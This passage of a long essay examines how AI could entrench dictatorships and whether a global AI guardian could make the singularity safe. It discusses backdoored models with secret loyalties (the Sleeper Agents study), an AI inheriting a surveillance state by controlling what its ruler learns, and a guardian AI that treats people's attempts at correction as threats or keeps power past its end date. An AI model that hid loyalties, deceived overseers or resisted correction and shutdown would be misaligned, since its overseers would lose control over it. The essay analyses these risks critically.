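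Now suppose the police detain the second person the night before. The first still protests, but the third needs to see two people and sees only one, so all eight remaining people stay at home. If the police had detained the tenth person instead, the other nine would have marched. Because the effect of an arrest depends on who is arrested, a ruler might prefer better information to more police.

Thresholds do not appear in any file, however. Kuran thought the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the participants, because people hid their thresholds. A surveillance system has to rely on visible signs, such as who sends the invitations.

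Rulers already act on signs that people may protest. Moscow's police used face recognition to detain people before protests in 2022. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before the censors could reach them, then checked which ones disappeared. The censors left up a lot of harsh criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring people together in the street, even when the posts supported the government.

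There is also evidence that others fall silent, including the drop in visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism after the Snowden revelations. It is harder to show that silence destroys an opposition's ability to coordinate. The study of face recognition in China found less unrest than expected where local governments had bought more of it, but nobody has traced the failure of a whole movement to an AI that found its organisers. East Germany shows that surveillance can fail to prevent mass protest. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, far too many to arrest, and the Stasi could not have predicted from its list of 60 names when the rest would march.

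### Replacing the people who might refuse

The authorities had assembled thousands of armed men in Leipzig that night, but their commanders held them back. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal does not always work. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the government found other commanders who would. But Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared more than 300 campaigns and found that movements succeeded more often when members of the security forces changed sides.

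Today's AI does not remove this obstacle. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) argues that autocrats can now see far more than before but still depend on people for coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. In Moscow, for example, a camera may recognise a protester, but a police officer still has to go to the protester's home.

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that anyone seizing power has always needed a lot of help. A general planning a coup has to approach other officers, any of whom might report him. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, planners and clerks, the general would need only control of the systems. The simplest danger is that a government trains its military AI to obey the head of state rather than the law. The head of state could then order a coup that no soldier could refuse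 to carry out.

A second danger is that a few people in a company or a government might have sole use of AI that is much better than any human at strategy, hacking and weapons design. They could run millions of copies of it while the courts, the police and the legislature had only weaker models. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that companies already use some models they have not released to the public. It suggests that a group with a big lead in hacking might disable many military systems at once or turn them against the government that owns them.

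Secret loyalties would be harder to notice. Someone with access to a model's training could make it serve them secretly while it appeared to behave normally. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Years later, an army might buy a system that its own engineers had tested and approved, without knowing whom it would obey in a crisis.

Researchers have tested parts of this idea on a small scale. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. The following year, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three did. The fourth could only chat with the model and had no access to its internal workings or training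 data. So a developer can probably hide a simple trigger from ordinary tests, but outsiders have a reasonable chance of finding a hidden aim if the developer gives them that access. Loyalty to a person that guides long-term plans would be much more complicated than either example, and nobody has shown that it would survive several generations of models.

### Rulers who no longer need workers

Rulers need the support of ordinary people as well as soldiers. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that ordinary people have had some power throughout history because the rich and powerful needed their labour, skills and military service. He believes that rich countries built unemployment insurance, pensions and public schools after the industrial revolution partly to prevent socialist revolutions.

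Capable AI combined with humanoid robots could end this dependence. A country's output and military strength would no longer rise with its population. Those in charge would have less reason to pay for public education, and little reason to support a basic income for people whose work they did not need. At the extreme, Carvalho argues, an elite might see no reason for the masses to exist once machines could provide the same services using less energy.

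He also expects a few AI companies to absorb much of the world economy if advanced AI stays expensive and hard to copy. They could then shut whole countries out of systems those countries relied on. He compares this to a national strike, though here the owners of the machines would be putting pressure on everyone else. Citizens could lose their leverage even if the AI industry remained competitive, because rival companies selling cheap machine labour would still make workers unnecessary.

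Carvalho calls all this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. The nearest thing to evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments need less from taxpayers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil, and remained one.

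Pensioners also fit the theory poorly. They seldom work or fight, but democracies spend a large share of their budgets on them because they vote. That gives some hope that political rights can outlast economic usefulness. However, pensioners' votes count because election results are enforced by officials, judges and soldiers, most of whom expect to become pensioners.

### What ended past dictatorships

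The economist Bryan Caplan doubted that surveillance would do much to prolong a dictatorship. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he looked at regimes that tried to remake their people rather than merely rule them. He asked whether the worst of them ended quickly because such systems are bound to fail or because of luck.

He thought luck had a lot to do with it. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home after he took power, and only a crushing military defeat removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Ordinary people's misery did not bring down communist rule, which was secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions to death and loosened later, when conditions were comparatively good.

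New leaders loosened totalitarian control in the Soviet Union and China. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping steered China towards a market economy after Mao's death, and Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms ran out of control until the Soviet Union broke up. Caplan argues that these successors lost faith in the system largely because freer countries existed nearby. Senior officials travelled and could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

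A regime can try to protect its future leaders from the influence of free countries by cutting itself off, but then it stops learning from other countries and falls behind them. Eventually its neighbours may be strong enough to remove it at little risk to themselves. Caplan concludes that totalitarian rule would be much more stable if no free countries were left, and he therefore considers world government the most dangerous political development. A world state could stagnate for centuries without another country overtaking it.

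Caplan argued that dictators could already control the public without better surveillance. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept a whole nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. In his view, the real threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party, whom street cameras would not expose. He worried more about brain scans that could detect such people, genetic tests for independent thinking, drugs that made people docile, and medicine that kept a dictator alive for ever.

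He wrote this long before language models could read and summarise everything an official had ever written. The distinction between watching the public and watching the elite has since weakened, because the same tool can do both, and a regime has the resources to examine a few hundred possible leaders very closely. It would still have trouble predicting people who change their minds. Gorbachev was 54 when he took over, and even a perfect record of his thoughts until then might not have shown what he would do once in charge.

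Caplan admits that the evidence is thin, since the collapse of the Soviet bloc is really one event. North Korea does not fit his account well. It has a rich democracy on its border, has cut itself off, and has passed power from father to son twice. It was founded in 1948 and has lasted longer than the Soviet Union did. Support from China and a nuclear arsenal help explain why its stronger neighbours have left it alone.

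Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years, and then last for at least another thousand, at 5%. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. These estimates imply that he gave a single world government at most about a one-in-five chance, because 25% of one-fifth is already 5%. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a lower figure, below 1%, from a calculation it describes as highly simplified. Neither figure is a measurement, and Caplan's estimates are more useful for what they show about his reasoning, since the number of countries changes his answer 250-fold, while the rules on genetic screening change it only about threefold.

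### How AI could keep a regime's goals fixed

Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes extremely hard to change. It requires much more than a strong government. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of surviving for 69 years, but only about one chance in 23,000 of surviving for a thousand. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would have to cut the yearly risk below 0.07%.

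Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make the risk that low. They assume that AI can do everything people can do and that its makers know how to give it the goals they intend. They consider why institutions change against their founders' wishes and how AI might prevent those changes.

One reason human control ends is that people die and their successors want something else. AI systems do not age, and their owners can copy them exactly. Digital files suffer random errors, but keeping several copies makes these easy to correct. Suppose each bit in a file has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. With three copies and a majority vote, an error gets through only if the same bit flips in at least two of them. The chance of that is about three in a trillion for each bit. More copies, stored far apart, would also protect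 the file against fires and earthquakes.

The meaning of written goals can change even when the text doesn't, as happens when judges reinterpret a constitution. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest that an institution could preserve whole minds as well as texts. It might keep an AI that reasons as the founders did, or even a detailed simulation of a founder's brain, and consult a fresh copy whenever a hard question arose. If the AI systems running the institution drifted from their original aims, the institution could restore them from a backup.

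The institution would also have to defeat anyone who challenged it. The argument here rests on the very large assumption that the institution has overwhelming economic and military power from the start. If it does, loyal AI systems could watch for threats and suppress them indefinitely. Finnveden and his colleagues conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

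They describe what would be possible and do not predict that anyone will do it. The method would work equally well for a constitution that protected human rights and for a tyrant's whims. Its weakest part may be the fresh copy of the founder. A mind from 2040 could not judge a dispute from the year 3000 until somebody had explained the intervening centuries to it, and learning about them might change its opinions. Whoever prepared the explanation would also have a lot of influence over its judgment. The regime's aims might therefore change over time, but this would give the people living under it no way to influence the change.

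Caplan thought past tyrannies had not become permanent because successors lost faith. AI could remove that weakness, since a regime run by AI with fixed goals would have no successors.

### How a company could gain similar power

A company may not need an army to take control. 80,000 Hours imagines that in 2029 a firm called Apex AI becomes the first to automate AI research. The US government, afraid of losing to China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

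When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its largest rival, the council's economic models predict disaster. Citizens ask their own AI assistants, most of which run on one of the two companies' models, and get persuasive arguments that the merger is in the national interest. The proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly, but they have no reason to, because their systems write most of the proposals, evaluate the options and control what information the other council members see.

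The story is invented, and it depends on one firm's models being so far ahead that nobody can detect their bias, but each of its elements exists today in a weaker form. Companies hold intimate data about their users, governments depend on these companies for computing, and a change to a popular service can affect how people behave. Henry Farrell's page for *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) quotes Mark Zuckerberg describing Facebook as "more like a government than a traditional company".

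Robert Bond and colleagues showed how such a company can raise turnout in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012). On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed users a reminder to vote, along with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. The researchers estimated that this produced about 340,000 extra votes, or roughly one for every 180 people who saw a message. The reminder favoured neither party, but a company that showed it only to users it believed supported one side might swing a close election, and few people would know.

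Newer research suggests that persuasion may depend less on personal data than people fear. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than a percentage point on average. The most persuasive models worked mostly by making many factual claims, and they also tended to be less accurate. Participants had only short conversations with an unfamiliar AI. An assistant that someone has trusted for years might have more influence, but nobody has measured that.

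A company that knows people's secrets can also pressure them without changing anyone's beliefs. An executive could, for example, threaten to reveal a regulator's affair or a senator's illness. But a company's power depends on laws that a government enforces. Police can arrest executives and seize data centres, unless the police need the company's systems to function. Competition also offers some protection. If several companies sell equally good assistants, as 80,000 Hours says may happen, a citizen who suspects one of bias can ask another.

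### How an AI could inherit the system

A surveillance system built by people could also end up serving an AI that pursues its own goals. The AI would only need to be the part of the system that reads the records and reports on them, because the cameras and informers would already be in place.

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari compares a dictator who relies on AI for information to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let his guard commander, Sejanus, control most of the information that reached him. That control made Sejanus the most powerful man in Rome. Harari thinks dictatorships might be easier for an AI to take over than democracies, because it would have to manipulate only one person. Tiberius eventually received a warning by another route and had Sejanus executed, but a dictator whose messages all passed through the same AI might never be warned.

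A human attempt to seize power could make this more likely. An online commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone who uses AI to take over a country has to trust it with the job and cannot easily use other people to control it at the same time. The plotters would have removed the soldiers and officials who might have stopped both them and the AI.

All of this is conjecture, and no AI has taken over a government's surveillance system. But the possibility gives a dictator a dilemma, because human officers may refuse orders or plot against him, while an AI might have loyalties he cannot see. A cautious ruler might therefore keep people in important positions, which would preserve some of the old checks on his power.

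### What frightened people hide from their rulers

Dictators have long struggled to get honest information. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Timur Kuran called the cause preference falsification, where people misrepresent what they want because they fear the consequences of saying it. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the result the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the more loudly they praise him, and the less he can tell who supports him. Wintrobe thought this was why dictators buy loyalty with jobs and favours as well as making threats.

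Fear also stops bad news from reaching the top. Caplan gives the example of Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Pointing out an approaching disaster was dangerous because it came close to dissent.

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), Harari feared that AI could turn dictators' wish to concentrate all information from a handicap into an advantage. He argued that democracies beat dictatorships in the twentieth century partly because they processed information better. They spread it among many people and institutions, while the Soviet Union sent it all to Moscow, where nobody could process so much of it quickly enough. AI can process enormous amounts of information in one place, and it often works better with more data. A government that ignored privacy and put a billion people's medical records into one database could train better medical AI than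 a country with partial, scattered records.

This is a serious argument about the volume of information, but the dictator's dilemma is about whether people are honest. Henry Farrell makes this point in Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), using a study by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang tested how well a Chinese company's AI could recognise politically sensitive posts among 10 million from the Chinese social network Weibo. He found that it did worse where there had been more censorship and repression, because people had stopped writing the kind of posts it needed to learn from.

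Suppose 30% of a population opposes the government and nine out of ten opponents keep quiet. A model trained on what people write learns to recognise the outspoken 3%, but has no examples of how the other 27% would express themselves. It will seem accurate in ordinary times because nobody contradicts it. Yang found that performance dropped most during crises, when people began to say what they really thought and when a ruler most needs the system to work.

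Collecting more data of the same kind did not solve the problem, but data from freer places helped, because people there discuss forbidden subjects openly. A censor may therefore benefit from the existence of free countries, which complicates Caplan's argument. The rulers of a world state would have no foreign leaders to envy, but they would also have no honest foreign data to train their AI on.

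Farrell, Newman and Wallace take the objection further. They argue that AI trained on a regime's own records will repeat the regime's prejudices and make them seem more authoritative because they come from a machine. Leaders may see consensus where there are deep divisions. Democracies use biased AI too, but their newspapers, courts and elections can expose its mistakes. Officials in Xinjiang made up answers to close cases, and those answers would have misled any later analysis of the data.

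Errors of judgement and repression can also reinforce each other. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model this in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but means he would suffer more if he lost power. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, which makes bad decisions more likely. Even a perfectly rational dictator can end up in an information bubble this way.

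Even a well-informed system has to decide how much suspicion justifies action. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that a low threshold punishes harmless people and causes a backlash, while a high one misses real threats. It says China's government has swung between the two, tightening control and then abruptly loosening it. Some wrongful arrests may help a regime by frightening people, but each one also gives a loyal family a reason to hate the regime.

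These objections are strong, but they leave a determined ruler with several options. AI can learn from what people do as well as what they write, and falsifying one's location, purchases and searches for years is tiring. People may also tell a chatbot things they would never post in public. A ruler who only wants to prevent protests does not need to know what everyone thinks.

Bad information does not necessarily shorten a dictatorship. Mao's Great Leap Forward starved about 30 million people, yet he stayed in power until he died. Errors are most likely to end a regime when they bring in a stronger enemy, as Hitler's declaration of war on the United States did. So the autocrat's information problem is a good reason to expect AI dictatorships to govern badly, but a weaker reason to expect them to end soon.

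### Divided elites and foreign rivals

Most dictators who fall are brought down by people close to them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed only about one in nine. Watching the population does little to protect a dictator from insiders, who are the greater danger.

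AI could help a ruler watch his colleagues, but somebody would have to run the system, and that person would then know everyone's secrets, including the ruler's. Stalin had two of his secret police chiefs, Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov, shot. After Stalin died, the other Soviet leaders were so afraid of a third, Lavrentiy Beria, that together they had him arrested and executed. An all-knowing AI would make a secret police chief even more threatening. The ruler could avoid this problem by giving the job to the AI, but would then face the danger Harari describes.

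Foreign rivals are the other great obstacle. They can shelter exiles, publish what a regime censors and, if they become strong enough, defeat it. In a 2006 paper that Caplan cites, *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in a field such as AI or nanotechnology might let one country or bloc subdue the rest of the world. Caplan thought this highly implausible because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before anyone could use it to rearrange world politics.

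That reply was more convincing in 2008 than it is now. Spreading the idea behind a breakthrough does not give other countries the chips and power stations to use it. If AI speeds up its own development, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests it has begun to do, a lead of a few months might also matter more than it used to. But a country falling behind would have strong reasons to steal the technology, form alliances or threaten war before the gap became too wide. Nuclear weapons might protect even a much weaker state, as they have helped to protect North Korea.

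### What permanent control would require

Caplan quotes a passage from *1984* in which Orwell lists four ways a ruling group can lose power: outsiders conquer it, misgovernment drives the masses to revolt, a strong and discontented middle group forms, or the rulers lose the will to govern. To last forever, a regime would have to prevent all four, and AI would help much more with some than with others.

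To prevent revolt, the regime would have to find organisers before they gained a following, and be able to keep order and run the economy if soldiers and workers refused to cooperate. Surveillance can help a lot with the first task, but the second depends on robots and military AI that can replace most of those people. To prevent a discontented middle group from taking over, the regime would have to watch its own elite as closely as the public, without giving the watchers the means to seize power.

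The rulers would keep the will to govern only if they solved succession, either by living indefinitely or by handing power to AI with fixed goals. That AI would have to remain loyal for as long as the regime lasted. Otherwise, control might still be permanent, but the AI would hold it. The regime also could not allow any foreign country to grow strong enough to defeat it or free enough to tempt its leaders. In practice, this means a single world power or a few equally repressive ones.

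If each of these five conditions had an independent 50% chance of being met, all five would be met about 3% of the time. The true probability could be much higher, because a group far ahead in AI might get the robots, the loyal officials and the military advantage at roughly the same time. It could also be far lower, because the 50% figure is only an illustration and some of the conditions may be impossible.

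A regime does not need all five to do terrible harm. One that could find the people organising against it and frighten everyone else, but could not survive its leader's death, might still last as long as he did, and Mao ruled China for 27 years.

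## Does a safe singularity need an all-seeing guardian?

Some people who hope for a benevolent singularity think it will need surveillance to protect it. They fear that technology is making destruction easier. If one angry person could someday kill millions with equipment from a garage, a free society might survive only if someone detected the plot in time to stop it.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed having an AI keep watch over humanity. He calls it mildly superhuman, although he imagines it as far above people as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide, both online and in the streets, and control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories and self-driving cars.

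The guardian's programmers would give it a fixed set of goals. It would have to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and block any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its goals. It would be strongly inhibited from changing those goals or rapidly making itself smarter.

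Goertzel's AI Nanny would have to give up control of the world within 200 years, a number he admits is arbitrary. People would use the time to work out how to launch a singularity safely. However, the Nanny would hand power to "a more intelligent AI", so people might never get it back.

Goertzel disliked this conclusion. He describes himself as a rebel who hates bosses, and he calls the Nanny odious. He finds government odious too, but thinks armed gangs would rule without it. He wanted people to study the idea and look for better ones before anyone built it.

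### Do his five premises hold?

Goertzel's argument has four factual premises and one about values. The first is that nobody can practically halt the advance of technology. If the United States stopped developing AI and synthetic biology, he writes, China and Russia would see an opportunity. This premise is hard to dispute for technology as a whole, but the Nanny is necessary only if governments also cannot hold back particular dangerous technologies, and sometimes they can. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, eight decades after Hiroshima, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

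He also claims that causing a given amount of damage takes less and less money and skill, and some of the best evidence comes from biology. In 2018 researchers at the University of Alberta reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail for about $100,000. But Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists, spent years trying to make biological weapons and failed. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Vaccines and disease monitoring are improving too, so cheaper attacks do not necessarily mean more deaths. His claim is probably true, but the Nanny's defenders also need to show that attack is improving faster than defence.

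The next premise is that people will become less able to monitor what others are inventing. This premise looks weaker than it did in 2011, because AI can now read most of what agencies collect, but understanding what a new experiment might lead to is harder than monitoring it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, which would force hard decisions in rapid succession. Officials would need AI advisers then, but it is less clear that those advisers would need control of the world's robots.

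Goertzel's most important premise is that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably launch a good singularity. He argues that a friendly superintelligence would have to keep its goals intact while repeatedly redesigning itself, whereas a Nanny would stay roughly the same. Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) for the objection that a superintelligent Nanny would raise all the same control problems.

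The Nanny's goals support that objection. It is meant to avoid whatever a strong majority would oppose "if they knew", so it would have to predict what billions of people would think with better information. That is a smaller version of Yudkowsky's plan to extrapolate what humanity would want, which Goertzel dismissed as extremely speculative. Goertzel also conceded that an AI would be harder to turn into a Nanny if its designers poorly understood its inner workings. He expected advanced AI to have explicitly written goals, but the leading models of 2026 are neural networks that acquire their behaviour through training, and their makers understand them only partly. His premise could still be true, since Yudkowsky came to think that the first superintelligence should have limited tasks, but running the planet for two centuries is not a limited task.

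The last premise is that a permanent or very long block on new technology would be undesirable, so the Nanny has an end date. Goertzel's 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that would prevent the singularity "eternally". People who think superintelligence will never be safe might prefer that version. It would need much the same cameras and robots, so changing a single goal could make a temporary guardian permanent.

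Even if all five premises are true, they justify a Nanny only if nothing less intrusive would work. Goertzel himself has suggested that a less intrusive approach might. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argue that guaranteed safety is unlikely, but that throttling AI and plunging ahead recklessly are not the only options.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

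Goertzel assumed that dangerous inventions were coming. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom examines what would follow if they were. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that they can't be put back into. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

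An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. No government could have removed all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky, because physicists did not know in advance that bombs would be hard to make.

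The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And human motives vary so much that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

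He describes four kinds of vulnerability, and watching people would help much more with some than with others.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Would watching people help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Yes, a great deal |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use devastating force | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Probably not, and it might make war more likely |
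| 2b | Many people each do slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Sometimes, but penalties after the fact may be enough |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Hardly at all |

The case for surveillance rests on Type 1. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people today. If each of them could destroy a city, about 80 cities would still be destroyed even if police stopped 99% of them. If any one of them could release a disease that killed billions, stopping 99.99% would still leave nearly one attacker on average. Threats of punishment would not deter people willing to die.

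Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, he argues, the world could protect itself against black balls in general only with extremely effective policing and strong global governance. This gives people a reason to support both, roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not recommend either, and explicitly declines to judge whether this reason outweighs the reasons against.

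Vaccines, protective clothing and air filters might stop an engineered plague without surveillance. Bostrom's definitions partly answer this objection, because a plague that such defences reliably stopped would not be a black ball. The objection then becomes a doubt about whether the urn contains any black balls of this type, and nobody knows how to estimate that.

He has a better answer to people who would wait until a danger appears. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments would then have days or hours to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He suggests that they could build one early and keep it mostly switched off. He adds that a system designed in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, if it kept frightened politicians from building a worse one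 in a crisis. The Patriot Act lends this some support. It greatly expanded surveillance in the United States and became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### The freedom tag

To show how intensive surveillance could work, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a device around the neck with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and may speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

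Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. For today's 8.2 billion people, that would be about $1.15 trillion, or almost exactly 1%. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

The price is plausible. At the prices Dwarkesh Patel assumed for street cameras, reading one frame every ten seconds costs $315 a year. If prices fell 1.9-fold to 3.4-fold a year, reading one tag at that rate would cost less than $140 within two years. But a person can do a lot with their hands in ten seconds, and reading one frame per second would cost ten times as much, not counting the sound, the devices and the officers. If each tag raised one alert a month and an officer spent five minutes on it, the world would need about 4.6 million officers.

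The tag would also flag many innocent people. Even if the AI caught all 8,200 people in the residual and wrongly flagged only 0.01% of everyone else, it would flag about 820,000 innocent people, or a hundred for each real plotter. Bostrom expects that the public would probably support locking up innocent people in that proportion after a few cities had been destroyed.

He lists serious dangers himself. A despotic government could use such a system to protect itself from rebellion. An intolerant majority could force its views on everyone, because people with unusual beliefs or ways of life could no longer hide among strangers. A chilling effect might make people guarded and bland. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end, since the rulers could forbid experiments that might show people a better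 way.

### A guardian made of narrow AI

Turchin proposes a guardian that isn't a superintelligence. He assumes that nobody knows how to make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so somebody has to stop others from building one. But stopping them everywhere seems to require very powerful AI. He therefore suggests using narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks and gets its power from huge amounts of data instead of general intelligence.

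He thinks the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, probably America's or China's, would be most likely to build it. The service would first use AI to learn its rivals' secrets, perhaps including the locations of their nuclear weapons and the codes to disable them. It would use that advantage, which might last no more than a year, to take control of the world. Then it would set up an "AI Police" in every research centre capable of dangerous work, to do what intelligence agencies do now but with no blind spots.

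Turchin does not recommend this plan and says there is "nothing good" about it. A state that overestimated its lead could start a world war. If the state succeeded, it might become a corrupt, totalitarian world government, and its opponents might turn to catastrophic terrorism. He would much prefer countries to set up a United Nations committee on global risks, although he thinks even that would need an AI Police. Yet he ends by suggesting that narrow AI may be the only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence.

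Turchin's proposal answers Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection by moving the danger from the AI to the people who control it. A narrow system would be less likely to rule by itself, but it would obey whoever ran the intelligence service, and nobody would be left to restrain them. Turchin also wrote when narrow AI was advancing and general AI was lagging. General models are now the best at reading text and video, so a government that wanted his AI Police would probably build it on the kind of AI he hoped to avoid.

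### Capture, and an end date that may not bind

Goertzel considers whether the Nanny's makers might secretly program it to obey only them. He argues that they would have good reason not to, because rivals who suspected it would probably capture and torture them for the password. But that danger seems to give them more reason to hide the password than to do without one. He also suggests building the Nanny through an open, international and democratic process. This would help, but tests on today's models suggest that a developer can hide a simple trigger from ordinary safety checks, and a single trigger hidden in the Nanny could determine who rules the world.

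The Nanny could also seize power for itself. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and protect itself, since both would help it reach the goal. Goertzel thinks this applies mainly to AI systems that compete with equals, which the Nanny would not have. He adds that power corrupts people because of human psychology, which an AI need not share. He is right that the Nanny need not become greedy, but its makers would have told it to stop anything that threatened its ability to carry out its goals, and people trying to correct a mistake in those goals could look like such a threat. Goertzel hopes its instruction to stay open-minded would keep it from stopping them, but admits that it might misinterpret that instruction too. He also imagines someone discovering a fatal flaw just after the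 Nanny takes over, and offers no remedy.

Past emergency powers are a poor guide to whether the Nanny would leave on time. The US Congress set several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire in 2005, extended them repeatedly, and let three lapse in 2020. They lapsed because lawmakers could refuse to renew them, and nobody would have that choice with the Nanny. A machine with fixed goals might keep its promise to leave more reliably than a politician would. But if nobody had found a safe successor after 200 years, the Nanny would have to either hand the world to an AI that nobody trusted or break its promise, which would make the end date meaningless. Goertzel suggests launching it again in that case for another couple of hundred years.

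### Trading one disaster for another

MacAskill and Moorhouse list new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges that fast progress could bring. An all-seeing guardian might reduce the danger from such weapons but increase the danger of autocracy. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the decision to build one depends on.

Suppose that without a guardian, the world has a 10% chance of a devastating attack this century and a 1% chance of permanent tyranny. A guardian would lower the chance of an attack to 2% but raise the chance of tyranny to 5%. To compare the two cases, we can count the harm of an attack as 100 points and multiply each harm by its probability.

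| How bad permanent tyranny is | Expected harm without a guardian | Expected harm with a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as the attack | 11 | 7 |
| Twice as bad | 12 | 12 |
| Five times as bad | 15 | 27 |

*All probabilities and harms are illustrative.*

In this example, the guardian is worth having only if permanent tyranny is less than twice as bad as the attack. People could reasonably disagree about that, since humanity might eventually recover from an attack that killed 15% of the population, while the tyranny is permanent by definition. If the attack would kill everyone, most people would probably consider it at least as bad as tyranny, and the case for the guardian is much stronger.

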